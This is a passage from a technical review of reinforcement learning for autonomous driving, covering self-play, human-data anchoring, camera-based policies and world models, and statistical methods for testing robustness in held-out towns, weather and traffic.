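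These results don't refute Gigaflow. The policies in the scaling test trained for a tenth as many steps, and because their rewards were fixed, they trained among identical drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues regard reward conditioning as highly effective, but they point out that Gigaflow needed an enormous amount of training for it. Reward conditioning still requires someone to choose the range of each weight. Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark also has no traffic lights or stop signs.

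Other recent work supports varying the drivers. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained a mixed population on 22 American motorway maps, and its policy clearly outperformed an earlier self-play method on 512 recorded scenes that neither had trained on. *TerraZero* (2026) instead varies the streets, using self-play on maps from about 262,000 nuPlan scenarios without human demonstrations.

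An easier remedy is to let the learned policy drive only when necessary. Distelzweig and colleagues combined their policy with the rule-based planner PDM, which stays in control unless all its proposed paths fail. In traffic with rule-based cars, the combination scored 57, compared with 45 for the learned policy alone and 24 for PDM alone.

### Half an hour of human driving

Human recordings can also steer self-play away from habits that people do not share. The usual method first trains an imitation model, the anchor, and then penalises the policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the anchor's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Cornelisse and colleagues calculate as

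sum over all actions of anchor probability × log(anchor probability / policy probability)

If the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and drives on with probability 0.2, a policy that reverses these probabilities has a divergence of 0.83, while one that brakes with probability 0.7 has a divergence of 0.03. Small departures therefore incur little penalty, and the policy can still correct the anchor's mistakes.

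Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a large imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings as the anchor. On Waymo's realism score, plain self-play got 0.710 and their anchored policy 0.741. They report a lower collision rate for their policy than for the two imitation models they compared it with, which had rates of 17% and 6%. They also tried rewarding the policy simply for choosing likely human actions, but this made its driving less varied and hardly more realistic. An anchor with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73.

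Cornelisse and colleagues found that the anchor needs very little data. Their self-play reward consisted only of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users replayed recorded human movements.

| Human data | Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
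| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the policy left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder. Only 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23.3% without the anchor. This may be partly because the anchored policy took more time, averaging 64 steps per episode instead of 38.

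Replayed drivers are a limited substitute for real ones because they do not react and may drive into a car that is in their way. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against these recordings. Those policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, so self-play is not the only training method that can overfit to one kind of traffic. In the 200 most difficult scenes, even the anchored self-play policies had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1–2.8%.

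## Training policies that drive from camera images

The self-play policies use privileged input, but an end-to-end policy has to find the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in camera images. Designers can train it by reinforcement learning on the images, by imitation of a privileged planner, by practice inside a learned model of traffic, or by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

### Why images make learning harder

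Rendering and larger networks make training from images slow. *Think2Drive* (Li et al., 2024) trained a privileged planner to expert level in CARLA in three days on one GPU. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia et al., 2025) reports that an earlier method that learned from images alone took about 57 days.

The reward also gives the policy little information about which parts of an image matter. *SECANT* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave its policy the last three frames of an 84 × 420 pixel panorama, or about 318,000 colour values per decision, while the reward is a single number. A privileged planner can read the state of a traffic light from one input, but a camera policy has to learn from its penalties that a few red pixels above the road matter more than a red van beside it. Yang and colleagues point out that consecutive frames can look almost identical but have very different rewards. When a light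 turns red, only a few pixels change, but crossing the stop line now brings a penalty.

Changes in weather and lighting can alter nearly every pixel in a camera image while the right action stays much the same. A network trained only on midday images may mistake a long shadow for the edge of the road. The right action does change a little on a wet road, where a car needs more room to brake.

### Distorting the training images

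One way to handle changing weather is image augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images. Anzalone and colleagues used it in their last two stages. Fan and colleagues distinguish weak augmentation, which barely changes the image, from strong augmentation, which distorts it heavily.

| Augmentation | Strength | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Weak | Cuts out a slightly different part of the view |
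| Cutout-colour | Strong | Covers a small rectangle with a random colour |
| Random convolution | Strong | Changes the colours with a random filter |
| Gaussian or impulse noise | Strong | Adds grain or coloured specks |
| Mixup | Strong | Blends in an unrelated photograph |
| Cutmix | Strong | Pastes in a patch of an unrelated photograph |

A distortion is useful only if it leaves the correct action unchanged. In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, a robot had to find a lamp in a room, and random cropping lowered its success rate in training from 69% to 51% because the crop sometimes removed the lamp. Cropping could also remove a traffic light near the edge of a camera image, and random recolouring could erase the difference between red and green.

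Strong augmentation makes image recognition more robust, but it disrupts reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, so when augmentation makes those estimates unstable, the training targets become unstable too. Imitation learning avoids this problem because the correct action stays the same however much the image changes.

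Fan and colleagues therefore split the training in two. An expert policy first learned by reinforcement learning with random cropping only. A student policy then learned to match the expert's actions while seeing heavily distorted versions of the clean images the expert saw. The student trained first on recordings of the expert's driving, then drove by itself while the expert supplied the correct action for each situation the student reached. This procedure, called DAgger, also counters covariate shift, because the student learns to recover from its own mistakes.

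The test used a figure-of-eight motorway in CARLA with 60 moving vehicles and pedestrians. The reward favoured progress and penalised collisions and abrupt steering. All policies trained in clear weather at noon. A policy trained only with random cropping averaged 684 m without a collision at noon but 26 m at a wet sunset. The student averaged 596 m at noon, less than the cropping-only policy, but 397 m at the wet sunset, two thirds of its noon distance.

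An alternative is to vary the simulator's appearance during training, but the variation has to cover the kinds of change the policy will face. Fan and colleagues also trained a policy with randomised scenes, deliberately keeping the training range narrower than the test range. The policy drove 595 m at a wet, cloudy noon but 9 m at a wet sunset.

### Trained at noon, tested at sunset

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use strong augmentation without a separate student. Their method, SCPL, adds four requirements to soft actor-critic:

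- The value estimate for a distorted image has to match the same target as the estimate for the original.
- The estimate should stay the same when the software blanks out all but the most influential pixels.
- From either version of the image, the network has to predict the reward and a compact description of the next moment.
- The policy should give each action a similar probability in both versions, and pays a KL penalty if it does not.

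The researchers trained at clear noon on the same CARLA motorway and tested in five other weather conditions, with ten episodes per condition and three training runs. The table gives the average distance driven without a collision within 1,000 time steps. SGQN is the best earlier method in their comparison.

| Weather | No augmentation | SGQN | SCPL | SCPL, share of clear-noon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
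| Clear noon (training) | 472 m | 614 m | 643 m | 100% |
| Wet noon | 468 m | 473 m | 564 m | 88% |
| Hard rain, noon | 306 m | 406 m | 442 m | 69% |
| Wet sunset | 23 m | 39 m | 271 m | 42% |
| Soft rain, sunset | 45 m | 59 m | 243 m | 38% |
| Medium rain, sunset | 44 m | 63 m | 242 m | 38% |
| Average of the five tests | 177 m | 208 m | 352 m | 55% |

Lighting affected driving distance more than rain did. SCPL kept 69% of its distance in hard rain at noon but only 42% on a wet road at sunset. Its advantage over the other methods was also clearest at sunset, when it drove at least twice as far as any of them and varied little between runs. In hard rain at noon, it led SGQN by 36 m, much less than its own standard deviation of 199 m.

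Sun and colleagues did not compare SCPL with SECANT, so it is unclear whether SCPL is an improvement. SECANT's student drove between 397 and 470 m in the same three sunset conditions, but these distances are not directly comparable with SCPL's because the two set-ups differ. At clear noon, a policy trained without augmentation drove 282 m in Fan and colleagues' SECANT experiments and 472 m in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

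Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the fourth requirement. Let α be the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities in the two kinds of weather, measured as total variation distance, and let ε be the largest advantage of any action, ignoring its sign. Their lemmas then imply

loss of return ≤ 2αε / (1 − γ)

(The paper's printed bound is proportional to α², which the lemmas do not support.) With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss could still be ten times ε. The argument assumes that only the road's appearance changes, but the test weather also made the road slippery. Training keeps α small only for the artificial distortions, so testing is needed to determine whether it stays small in real rain.

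### Privileged teachers and camera students

SECANT's expert received the same images as its student. If the teacher instead receives privileged input, it can quickly learn to drive by reinforcement learning, and the student only has to learn to match the teacher's actions from images. Zhang and colleagues trained camera policies this way in 2021, with Roach as the teacher. The student never receives Roach's reward, but by copying Roach it can inherit bad behavior that the reward caused, such as a tendency to wait at green lights.

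Unlike human recordings, a trained teacher can provide an action for any situation the student gets into, and it can give a probability for every action instead of one example. Rowe and colleagues' 2026 system also trains a student from a teacher, which is itself trained by self-play.

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for TCP, an imitation-trained camera policy, with and without guidance from a privileged teacher. The scores give some idea of how much a teacher helps. They come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one difficult situation each. A route counts as a success if the car finishes it in time without an infraction.

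| Measure | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 49.3 | 59.9 |
| Successful routes | 30% | 30% |
| Traffic signs | 29% | 46% |
| Overtaking | 7% | 24% |
| Emergency braking | 40% | 52% |
| Merging | 17% | 9% |

The teacher raised the driving score by more than 10 points, but the policy did not complete more routes successfully. It got better at overtaking and obeying signs but worse at merging.

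Some of the teacher's decisions depend on information that the student's cameras cannot capture, so the student cannot learn to reproduce them. Suppose the teacher is given the positions of people hidden behind parked vans. It stops for one van in ten, because a child is about to step out, and passes the others at 8 m/s. In the student's images, all ten vans look similar. If the student is trained to minimise squared error, it will pass every van at the average speed of 7.2 m/s, which is too fast to stop for the child. A policy that learned from its own collisions could learn to slow down at every van. Designers can reduce the problem by hiding from the teacher whatever the cameras could not see, which makes the teacher more cautious.

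### Linking two world models

A world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change after each action. The policy can then practise on the predictions, which are much cheaper to compute than simulated driving. Think2Drive does this with privileged input. Raw2Drive extends the idea to cameras by training two world models and making the camera version imitate the privileged one:

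1. A privileged world model and a planner learn together from exact positions.
2. A second world model receives camera images. It learns to reconstruct the scene and to keep its internal state close to that of the privileged model as both predict several steps ahead.
3. A camera policy practises inside the second model. The privileged model follows the same actions in parallel and supplies the reward.
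4. The camera policy also learns to match the action probabilities of the privileged planner.

World models' predictions are partly random, so two good models could predict different things by chance. Yang and colleagues prevent this by drawing each random value once, from the camera model, and using it in both models. At test time the car uses only the camera model.

The camera model does not predict rewards, which is unusual for a world model. Yang and colleagues tested this choice on ten difficult routes, repeating each experiment three times.

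| What the camera model learns to predict | Driving score | Successful routes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| The scene | 83.5 | 7.5 |
| The scene and the reward | 46.6 | 3.4 |
| The scene, the reward and whether the episode continues | 34.5 | 2.2 |

Learning to predict the reward from images nearly halved the driving score, which supports the paper's point about similar frames with different rewards. Matching the internal states was just as important, since the policy scored zero without any matching.

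The final policy trained on 1,000 routes in varied weather and scored 71.4 on Bench2Drive, succeeding on 50% of routes. Think2Drive scored 91.9 and succeeded on 85%, so switching from exact positions to cameras lowered the score by about 20 points and the success rate by 35 percentage points. In emergency-braking situations, the camera policy succeeded 60% of the time and Think2Drive 90%. Several of the same researchers created the benchmark, and Jaeger and colleagues' reimplementation of Think2Drive scored only 7 on longer routes, so Think2Drive's score may not carry over to other tests.

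In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Raw2Drive beat all nine imitation-based methods, the best of which scored 64.2. But other imitation-trained policies score higher than Raw2Drive on Bench2Drive, including TransFuser++ at 84.2 and SimLingo-Base at 85.9. Reinforcement learning from camera images is therefore workable in CARLA but has not overtaken imitation learning there.

On CARLA's official routes of 7 to 10 km, Raw2Drive scored about 4 and completed less than a tenth of the distance. Yang and colleagues consider these routes a poor test because penalties accumulate and a blocked car cannot attempt the later situations. They add that the routes start with leaving a parking space, which needs unusually sharp steering. These objections to the scoring are fair, but a car that often fails to get past the start of a route isn't ready for a long drive.

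### Trial and error in reconstructed streets

CARLA's images still look different from real ones. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using 3D Gaussian splatting to turn recordings of real streets into training scenes. This technique represents a street as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software can render them quickly from new positions, so the car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images.

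Training started with 2,000 hours of human driving. The network first learned to detect road users and lane markings, then to imitate the drivers. For the final stage, the researchers picked 4,305 recordings of risky situations in dense traffic and reconstructed each one, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. During this stage, PPO updates alternated with further imitation.

The reward consists of four penalties, for:

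- hitting a moving road user
- hitting a static obstacle
- straying too far from the human driver's path
- pointing too far away from the human driver's direction

Each of these events also ends the episode, because the rendered images become noisy afterward. The policy therefore gets little practice at recovering from a large error or swerving far from the recorded path.

The reward does not favour progress, so the imitation updates have to keep the car moving. The reward penalises distance from the nearest point on the human's path, so a car that stops on the path loses nothing unless a replayed vehicle runs into it. Parking therefore scores higher than crashing, which is not true of most rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, but it also scores the same as a perfect drive.

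Gao and colleagues added direct guidance to make the penalties more informative. For example, if the car is heading for a collision with something in front, the guidance raises the probability of every braking action. PPO on its own would adjust only the action the car had tried.

| Final training stage | Collision ratio in test scenes |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% |
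| Four reinforcement updates per imitation update | 8.9% |
| The same mix without the guidance | 24.9% |
| The same mix with the guidance but without PPO | 18.7% |

The best mix reduced collisions from about 77 of the 337 scenes to 30. Without the guidance, PPO with the penalties did no better than imitation. Gao and colleagues describe the collision rate as three times lower than that of earlier methods, based on a comparison with VADv2 at 27.0%. The rate is 2.6 times lower than with imitation in their own system.

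Some of the improvement could come from slower driving. The nine test measures cover collisions, deviations from the human path and smoothness, but none measures progress. The test scenes also share the weaknesses of the training scenes. In both, other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, and the rendering is poor for pedestrians, low light and views that the original cameras did not capture. The policies' training is therefore least realistic around pedestrians and at dusk.

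### Refining only the hard cases

Reconstructing thousands of streets takes substantial resources. R2SE (Liu et al.) uses the original recordings instead. It starts from a policy trained by imitation and ranks the training scenes by the policy's planning errors, perception errors and uncertainty. It then trains the policy with reinforcement learning on the hardest 1%, mixed with some ordinary scenes to limit forgetting.

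For each scene, the policy proposes a set of possible paths. A simple simulation moves the car along each path among the recorded traffic, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring paths more likely. The main reward is the score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real driving data:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A stationary car with full marks for time to collision and comfort would score 7/12, or 0.58, while a collision can reduce the score to zero. If a successful drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0, driving scores higher on average than standing still unless more than 42% of drives end in a crash.

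R2SE trains small add-on sets of weights and leaves the original network unchanged. If their outputs differ too much in a new scene, the car falls back on the original policy. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, retraining the whole network caused severe forgetting.

On more than 12,000 NAVSIM test scenes, the policy's score rose from 87.0 to 91.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Progress rose from 81.8 to 86.8, which accounts for a little under half of the gain. The rest came from higher scores for staying on the road (95.3 to 97.9), time to collision (93.9 to 96.4) and avoiding collisions (98.1 to 99.0). The training reward uses the same formula as the test score, so this result mainly shows that the policy learned to optimise that formula in new scenes. On Bench2Drive, a more independent test, the driving score rose by 2.1 points and the success rate by 2.3.

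Training on recordings takes little compute because no new images are needed, but it loses much of the benefit of trial and error. The simulation checks a path of about four seconds and then stops. The policy never receives the images that the cameras would have captured after a bad decision, so it cannot learn by trying to correct one. Liu and colleagues leave training in reconstructed, reactive scenes to future work.

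### What driving companies have published

Company researchers helped develop several of these methods. *RAD* has 14 authors, eight of whom list an affiliation with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving chips and software. *WorldRFT*, by Yang, Lu and colleagues, combines a world model with reinforcement fine-tuning, and six of its ten authors list the Chinese car maker Li Auto. Fan worked on *SECANT* during an internship at NVIDIA.

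Co-authorship shows that a company is investigating a method, but not that its cars use it. *Raw2Drive* (2025) describes imitation as still the mainstream approach in industry and notes that driving companies had not officially reported how they train their systems. The clearest measured effect in this company-backed work is *RAD*'s fall in collisions from 22.9% to 8.9%. That result comes from 337 reconstructed scenes, with no road test, so it doesn't show how many crashes reinforcement learning would prevent in customers' cars.

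## Testing in unseen towns, weather and traffic

To show that a policy is robust, researchers need to test it in conditions that were absent from its training, called held-out conditions. These can differ from the training conditions in several ways at once. If a policy gets a low score in a new town with rain and heavy traffic, researchers can't tell from that score which of the three lowered it.

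### Changing one condition at a time

Five tests can separate the effects of town, weather and traffic. The first keeps all three as they were in training, as a reference. The next three each change one of these, and the last changes all three, because difficulties can compound. For example, a car that copes with dark streets and crossing pedestrians separately may still miss a pedestrian in the dark.

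Sun and colleagues' weather tests include a useful pair of this kind, wet noon and wet sunset. Without the wet noon test, readers might have blamed rain for a loss that came mostly from the change of light.

A claim about a curriculum also needs a control, meaning the same network trained for the same number of steps without the curriculum and put through the same held-out tests. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim tested their full policy in seven new towns, but they tested the versions without one or both schedules only in the training town, so the full policy's success in the new towns is not evidence that the curriculum helped it there. Training another control on the curriculum's scenarios in shuffled order would separate the effect of the order from that of the scenarios.

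*Driving on Memory* (2026) gives a reason to test models in places excluded entirely from training. A model that used ten stored memories of its surroundings instead of current camera images scored 86.9 on NAVSIM, even with position errors typical of consumer-grade equipment. The imitation policy that R2SE started from scored 87.0 with live sensor data. A good score on familiar streets may therefore largely reflect knowledge of those streets.

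### From NoCrash to paired routes

The three traffic levels that Anzalone and colleagues used come from NoCrash, a benchmark that Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In the original CARLA benchmark, an episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal, even if it hit something on the way, and only one of the four tasks had any moving road users. In NoCrash, an episode ends in failure if a collision exceeds a set force. Its three tasks use the same 25 pairs of starts and goals and differ only in traffic, with the town either empty, in regular traffic or in dense traffic. The benchmark reserves one of its two towns and two of its six weather settings for testing. Running a red light does not fail an episode unless it leads to a collision.

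Several early policies often failed in dense traffic in the new town. In the infraction analysis in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021), the best of three earlier methods succeeded in 42% of dense-traffic episodes in the training town and 21% in the new one. The paper's own policy, which used a compact description of the scene as input instead of images, succeeded in 95% and 91%.

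Later researchers kept the names of the traffic levels but changed the test, so a success rate "in dense traffic" means little without the details. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), the paper that introduced Roach, moved NoCrash to a newer version of CARLA and added a "busy" level because dense traffic often jammed. In *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023), regular traffic means 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, and dense traffic means 70 and 150. Anzalone and colleagues used more vehicles at both levels, and more pedestrians in dense traffic. In the 2023 paper, an episode also fails after any infraction, including running a red light.

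*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates changes more strictly, using 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a deliberate change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. A rule-based driver with privileged input succeeded on 97% of the ordinary routes and 95% of the changed ones, so nearly all the changed routes are solvable. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points, on the changed routes.

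The losses depended heavily on the kind of change. For the four strongest models, a combination of driving score and success rate fell by 7% when the car had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, but by 54% when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Perception errors cannot fully explain the losses, because PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives exact object positions, fell from 100 to 0 at roadworks when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. The 100 pairs of routes cover 17 types of situation, so the results for each type rest on few routes. The seven models tested include none of the curriculum or self-play policies described earlier, so it is unknown how well those policies would perform.

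### What the main studies held out

The last column gives the largest drop in average result for a single policy from each study. The number of episodes for Abouelazm and colleagues is inferred from their results.

| Study | Held out | Input | Other road users | Test episodes | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anzalone and colleagues | 7 towns, 6 weather settings | Cameras, some privileged data | Up to 100 vehicles and 200 pedestrians | Not stated | None; collision rate highest in the training town |
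| *CORAL* | 7 towns | Lidar, privileged route and traffic-light data | None | 100 per town | Success from 99% to 68% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Intersections | Camera, own motion | Vehicles, obstacles | Probably 100 per traffic density | Curriculum policy: success from 80% to 56% as traffic doubled |
| Jaeger and colleagues (CaRL, in CARLA) | No towns | Privileged | Vehicles, pedestrians | 36 routes, three times per training run | Not measured |
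| Distelzweig and colleagues | Types of driver | Privileged | Rule-based, learned or replayed | 1,000 scenes per type | Self-play policy: score from 59 to 37 |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 weather settings | Camera | Moving traffic | 10 per setting and training run | SCPL: distance from 643 m to 242 m |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | Obstacles, layouts, behaviour | Cameras, lidar or privileged | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | 100 pairs, three times | PlanT 2.0: success from 85% to 58% |

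CaRL was trained and tested in the same CARLA towns, Towns 1 to 6. Its nuPlan benchmark also allows training in the test cities. Jaeger and colleagues state that they did not investigate new towns, so CaRL's CARLA score of 64 is evidence of skill but not of robustness to unfamiliar streets.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested only at new intersections and published no results for the training ones, so readers cannot calculate how much the policy's performance dropped at the new ones. Anzalone and colleagues averaged their results over weather and traffic, which hides the effect of each.

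### What twenty successes can prove

The policy in *CORAL* reached its goal in all 20 recorded episodes on the longest routes. If a policy's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is *p*²⁰. The 95% two-sided interval reaches down to the rate at which this chance is 2.5%:

*p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

A policy that fails on one route in six could therefore have produced the same perfect record. Saleem and Kim also recorded these episodes in the training town, ten of them when the policy was only halfway through the last stage. Their later test of the finished policy is stronger evidence. It succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, which gives a confidence interval for the success rate of 94.6% to almost 100%. Showing that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time would take about 370 episodes without a failure.

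Comparing two policies takes more episodes still. In half-density traffic, the automatic curriculum of Abouelazm and colleagues succeeded 80% of the time and random sampling 71%. They do not state the number of test episodes, but every rate in their results is a whole percentage printed with a zero after the decimal point, which suggests 100 per traffic density. On that assumption, the standard error of the difference is

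√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 12 points. The next table applies the same calculation to other comparisons.

| Comparison | Success rates | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic curriculum and random sampling, 50% density | 80%, 71% | 9 | −2.9 to 20.9 |
| The same, 75% density | 68%, 55% | 13 | −0.4 to 26.4 |
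| The same, 100% density | 56%, 35% | 21 | 7.5 to 34.5 |
| CORAL with and without the route schedule | 99%, 90% | 9 | 2.8 to 15.2 |

The difference between the two policies is clear in full traffic but not at half density. CORAL's 9-point difference is clearer than the other 9-point difference because success rates near 100% vary less by chance. An experiment would need about 350 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 71% and 80%.

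The calculation treats the two sets of episodes as independent, but Abouelazm and colleagues ran every policy in the same scenarios, so a paired comparison could be more informative. Suppose the curriculum policy solved nine scenarios that the other policy failed, and failed none that the other solved. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of only 0.4%. If the curriculum policy instead solved 24 scenarios that the other failed, and failed 15 that the other solved, the probability would be about 20%. Both cases give 80% against 71%, so researchers should publish the result for each scenario.

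### Repeating the training

These intervals describe particular trained networks. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights and the random choices during training, can produce a policy that drives much better or worse. Codevilla and colleagues found that even imitation policies trained on the same recordings varied considerably in how well they drove in new conditions when only the initial weights or the order of the samples changed.

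Reinforcement learning results can vary at least as much between training runs. In experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, Roach with its original settings averaged a driving score of 22 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 and a 95% interval for the average of 22 ± 17. CaRL's standard deviation over three runs was 2, which gives an interval of 64 ± 5. CaRL's lead is therefore clear, but a single Roach run could have made it look much smaller or larger.

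For a success rate, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between training runs) / *S* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*S* × *N*)

*S* is the number of training runs, and *N* is the number of test episodes per run. If *p* is 75% and the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, testing one network in 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Testing five networks in 100 episodes each gives 4.9 points, with half as many episodes in total. Extra episodes cannot make up for having only one training run, as *CORAL* does.

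### Scores that mislead

Counting collisions per episode can make a slow car seem safer than it is. Suppose one car drives at 30 km/h and collides every 5 km on average, while another drives at 10 km/h and collides every 2.5 km. In a three-minute episode, the faster car covers 1.5 km and averages 0.3 collisions. The slower one covers 0.5 km and averages 0.2, even though it collides twice as often per kilometre.

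Speed may explain part of the difference in collisions between the policies of Abouelazm and colleagues. At half density, the policy trained on fixed scenarios collided most, but it also drove at 3.1 m/s, compared with 2.3 m/s for the curriculum policy. The comparison with random sampling is more convincing evidence for the curriculum, because the curriculum policy drove slightly faster than the randomly trained one and still collided less.

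Short routes can also make a collision rate look low. The final policy in *CORAL* collided in 1% of episodes in its training town. At roughly 125 m per route, that is one collision in about 12 km. Because the test recorded only one collision, the 95% interval for the true distance between collisions runs from about 2 km to 500 km. In the new town where it did worst, the policy collided more than once every 500 m.

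A higher return does not necessarily mean safer driving either. The curriculum policy of Anzalone and colleagues earned more reward than its control but was no better at avoiding collisions. Even a driving score can stay almost the same while reliability falls. TCP, one of the camera policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, lost less than 1% of its driving score on the changed routes but almost 20% of its success rate. Its driving score was only 24.7 to begin with, so the small drop is not much of an achievement. Researchers should therefore report both the starting level and the change.

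Scores from different benchmarks, or from different versions of the same benchmark, are not directly comparable. For example, Gigaflow's score on Longest6 can't be compared with CaRL's on longest6 v2, because traffic in the newer version can reach 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as in the original. TCP beats UniAD on Bench2Drive, 59.9 to 45.8, but loses to it on the unchanged routes of *Fail2Drive*, 24.7 to 47.5.

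The choice of scenes can reverse a ranking within a single benchmark. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy clearly beat the rule-based planner PDM on 1,000 busy scenes they selected, with rule-based cars as the surrounding traffic. On 1,000 random scenes, PDM scored 64 and the self-play policy 58. Busy scenes test how a planner negotiates with other drivers, while random scenes better reflect ordinary driving, so a fair comparison includes both.

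### Bad weather, faulty sensors and hostile traffic

Many recent tests of driving models in bad weather or with faulty sensors are open-loop. The model plans a path from recorded images, and software compares the path with what the human driver did or checks whether it would hit anything. The car never follows the plan, so the model doesn't have to deal with the results of its own mistakes, as it would in a closed-loop test, where it controls the car.

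Open-loop tests take little enough compute to run on a large scale. *Lost in Fog* (2026) covers 1,996 scenarios under eight kinds of image disturbance. In *GraphWorld* (2026), simulated snow, rain and fog roughly doubled the planner's average open-loop collision rate, from 0.08 on clean images to between 0.16 and 0.17. The SparseDrive baseline had rates of 0.30 to 0.36 in the same weather, so GraphWorld's planner was the more robust of the two.

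Open-loop results may be a poor guide to how well a planner actually drives. *WorldOcc* (2026) compared open-loop path error with closed-loop score for nine planner variants and found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.14). The sample is small, but two variants with path errors of only 0.32 m and 0.35 m scored below 0.05 in closed-loop driving, while a simple network with an error of 0.36 m scored 0.18.

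A test with a real car gave a similar result. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h on a street with parked cars and no lane markings. One was a camera network modelled on DAVE-2 that controlled only the steering, and the other was a modular system that used lidar. The researchers used software to distort the live sensor data before it reached each system.

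Lambertenghi and colleagues had first measured the effect of each distortion on recordings. A high-pass filter, which keeps mainly the edges in an image, hardly changed the camera network's steering predictions; the average squared error was 0.10. On the road, the strongest version of the filter led to a collision near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much error as the filter on recordings, yet the car finished the route even at the highest severity. With lidar, randomly thinning the data removed 26% of detections on average, and the car still finished. Noise added around individual objects removed only 6%, but the car collided at every severity tested. The researchers observed vehicles briefly disappearing from the lidar system's detections and reappearing, which an average does not show.

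Their 119 road runs cover dozens of distortions at several severities, so any single result could be luck, but the broader mismatch between results on recordings and on the road is less likely to be. They also retrained the camera network on a mixture of clean and distorted images. It then drove better in real rain, in glare and with dirt on the windscreen, and as well as before in normal conditions. This is encouraging for image augmentation, although each condition had only three runs.

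*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead has the model keep adjusting itself while it drives. Under severe image noise, this raised the driving scores of all five models tested on ten Bench2Drive routes. But where several configurations were available, the researchers reported the one that scored highest on those same routes, which favours lucky results. With only ten routes, one extra success raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Choosing the configuration on separate routes would make the test fairer.

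Unusual traffic can greatly reduce driving performance even when the sensors work perfectly. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports sharply lower scores and completion rates when nearby vehicles behave adversarially. Tests with replayed traffic, such as the 800 real scenarios at 15 intersections in *DriveE2E* (2025), cannot measure this properly because the other vehicles do not react. In one *WorldOcc* scene, a car that followed the human driver's recorded path finished safely in the recorded traffic but collided when the other vehicles drove differently, in both normal and adversarial traffic.

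### What a robustness report should state

A reader can check a claim of robustness if the report gives:

- the towns, weather settings and traffic used in training and in each test, with the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians
- the policy's inputs, including any privileged ones
- the versions of the simulator and benchmark, and the rule for success
- separate results for the training conditions and for each held-out condition, for both the policy and its control
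- the number of training runs and test episodes, with intervals and the variation between runs
- how the researchers chose the network and settings that they tested
- the distance driven, the average speed and the success rate
- collisions per kilometre, separately for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, with the speed of impact

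## What the training does and does not guarantee about safety

Training with an ordinary reward function does not guarantee that a policy's crash rate will stay below a given limit, or that the policy will never have certain kinds of crashes. Tests in held-out conditions only estimate how often it crashes. Designers who want stronger assurance can add a constraint to the training problem, let separate software override the policy, or collect evidence on the road.

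### A penalty is a price

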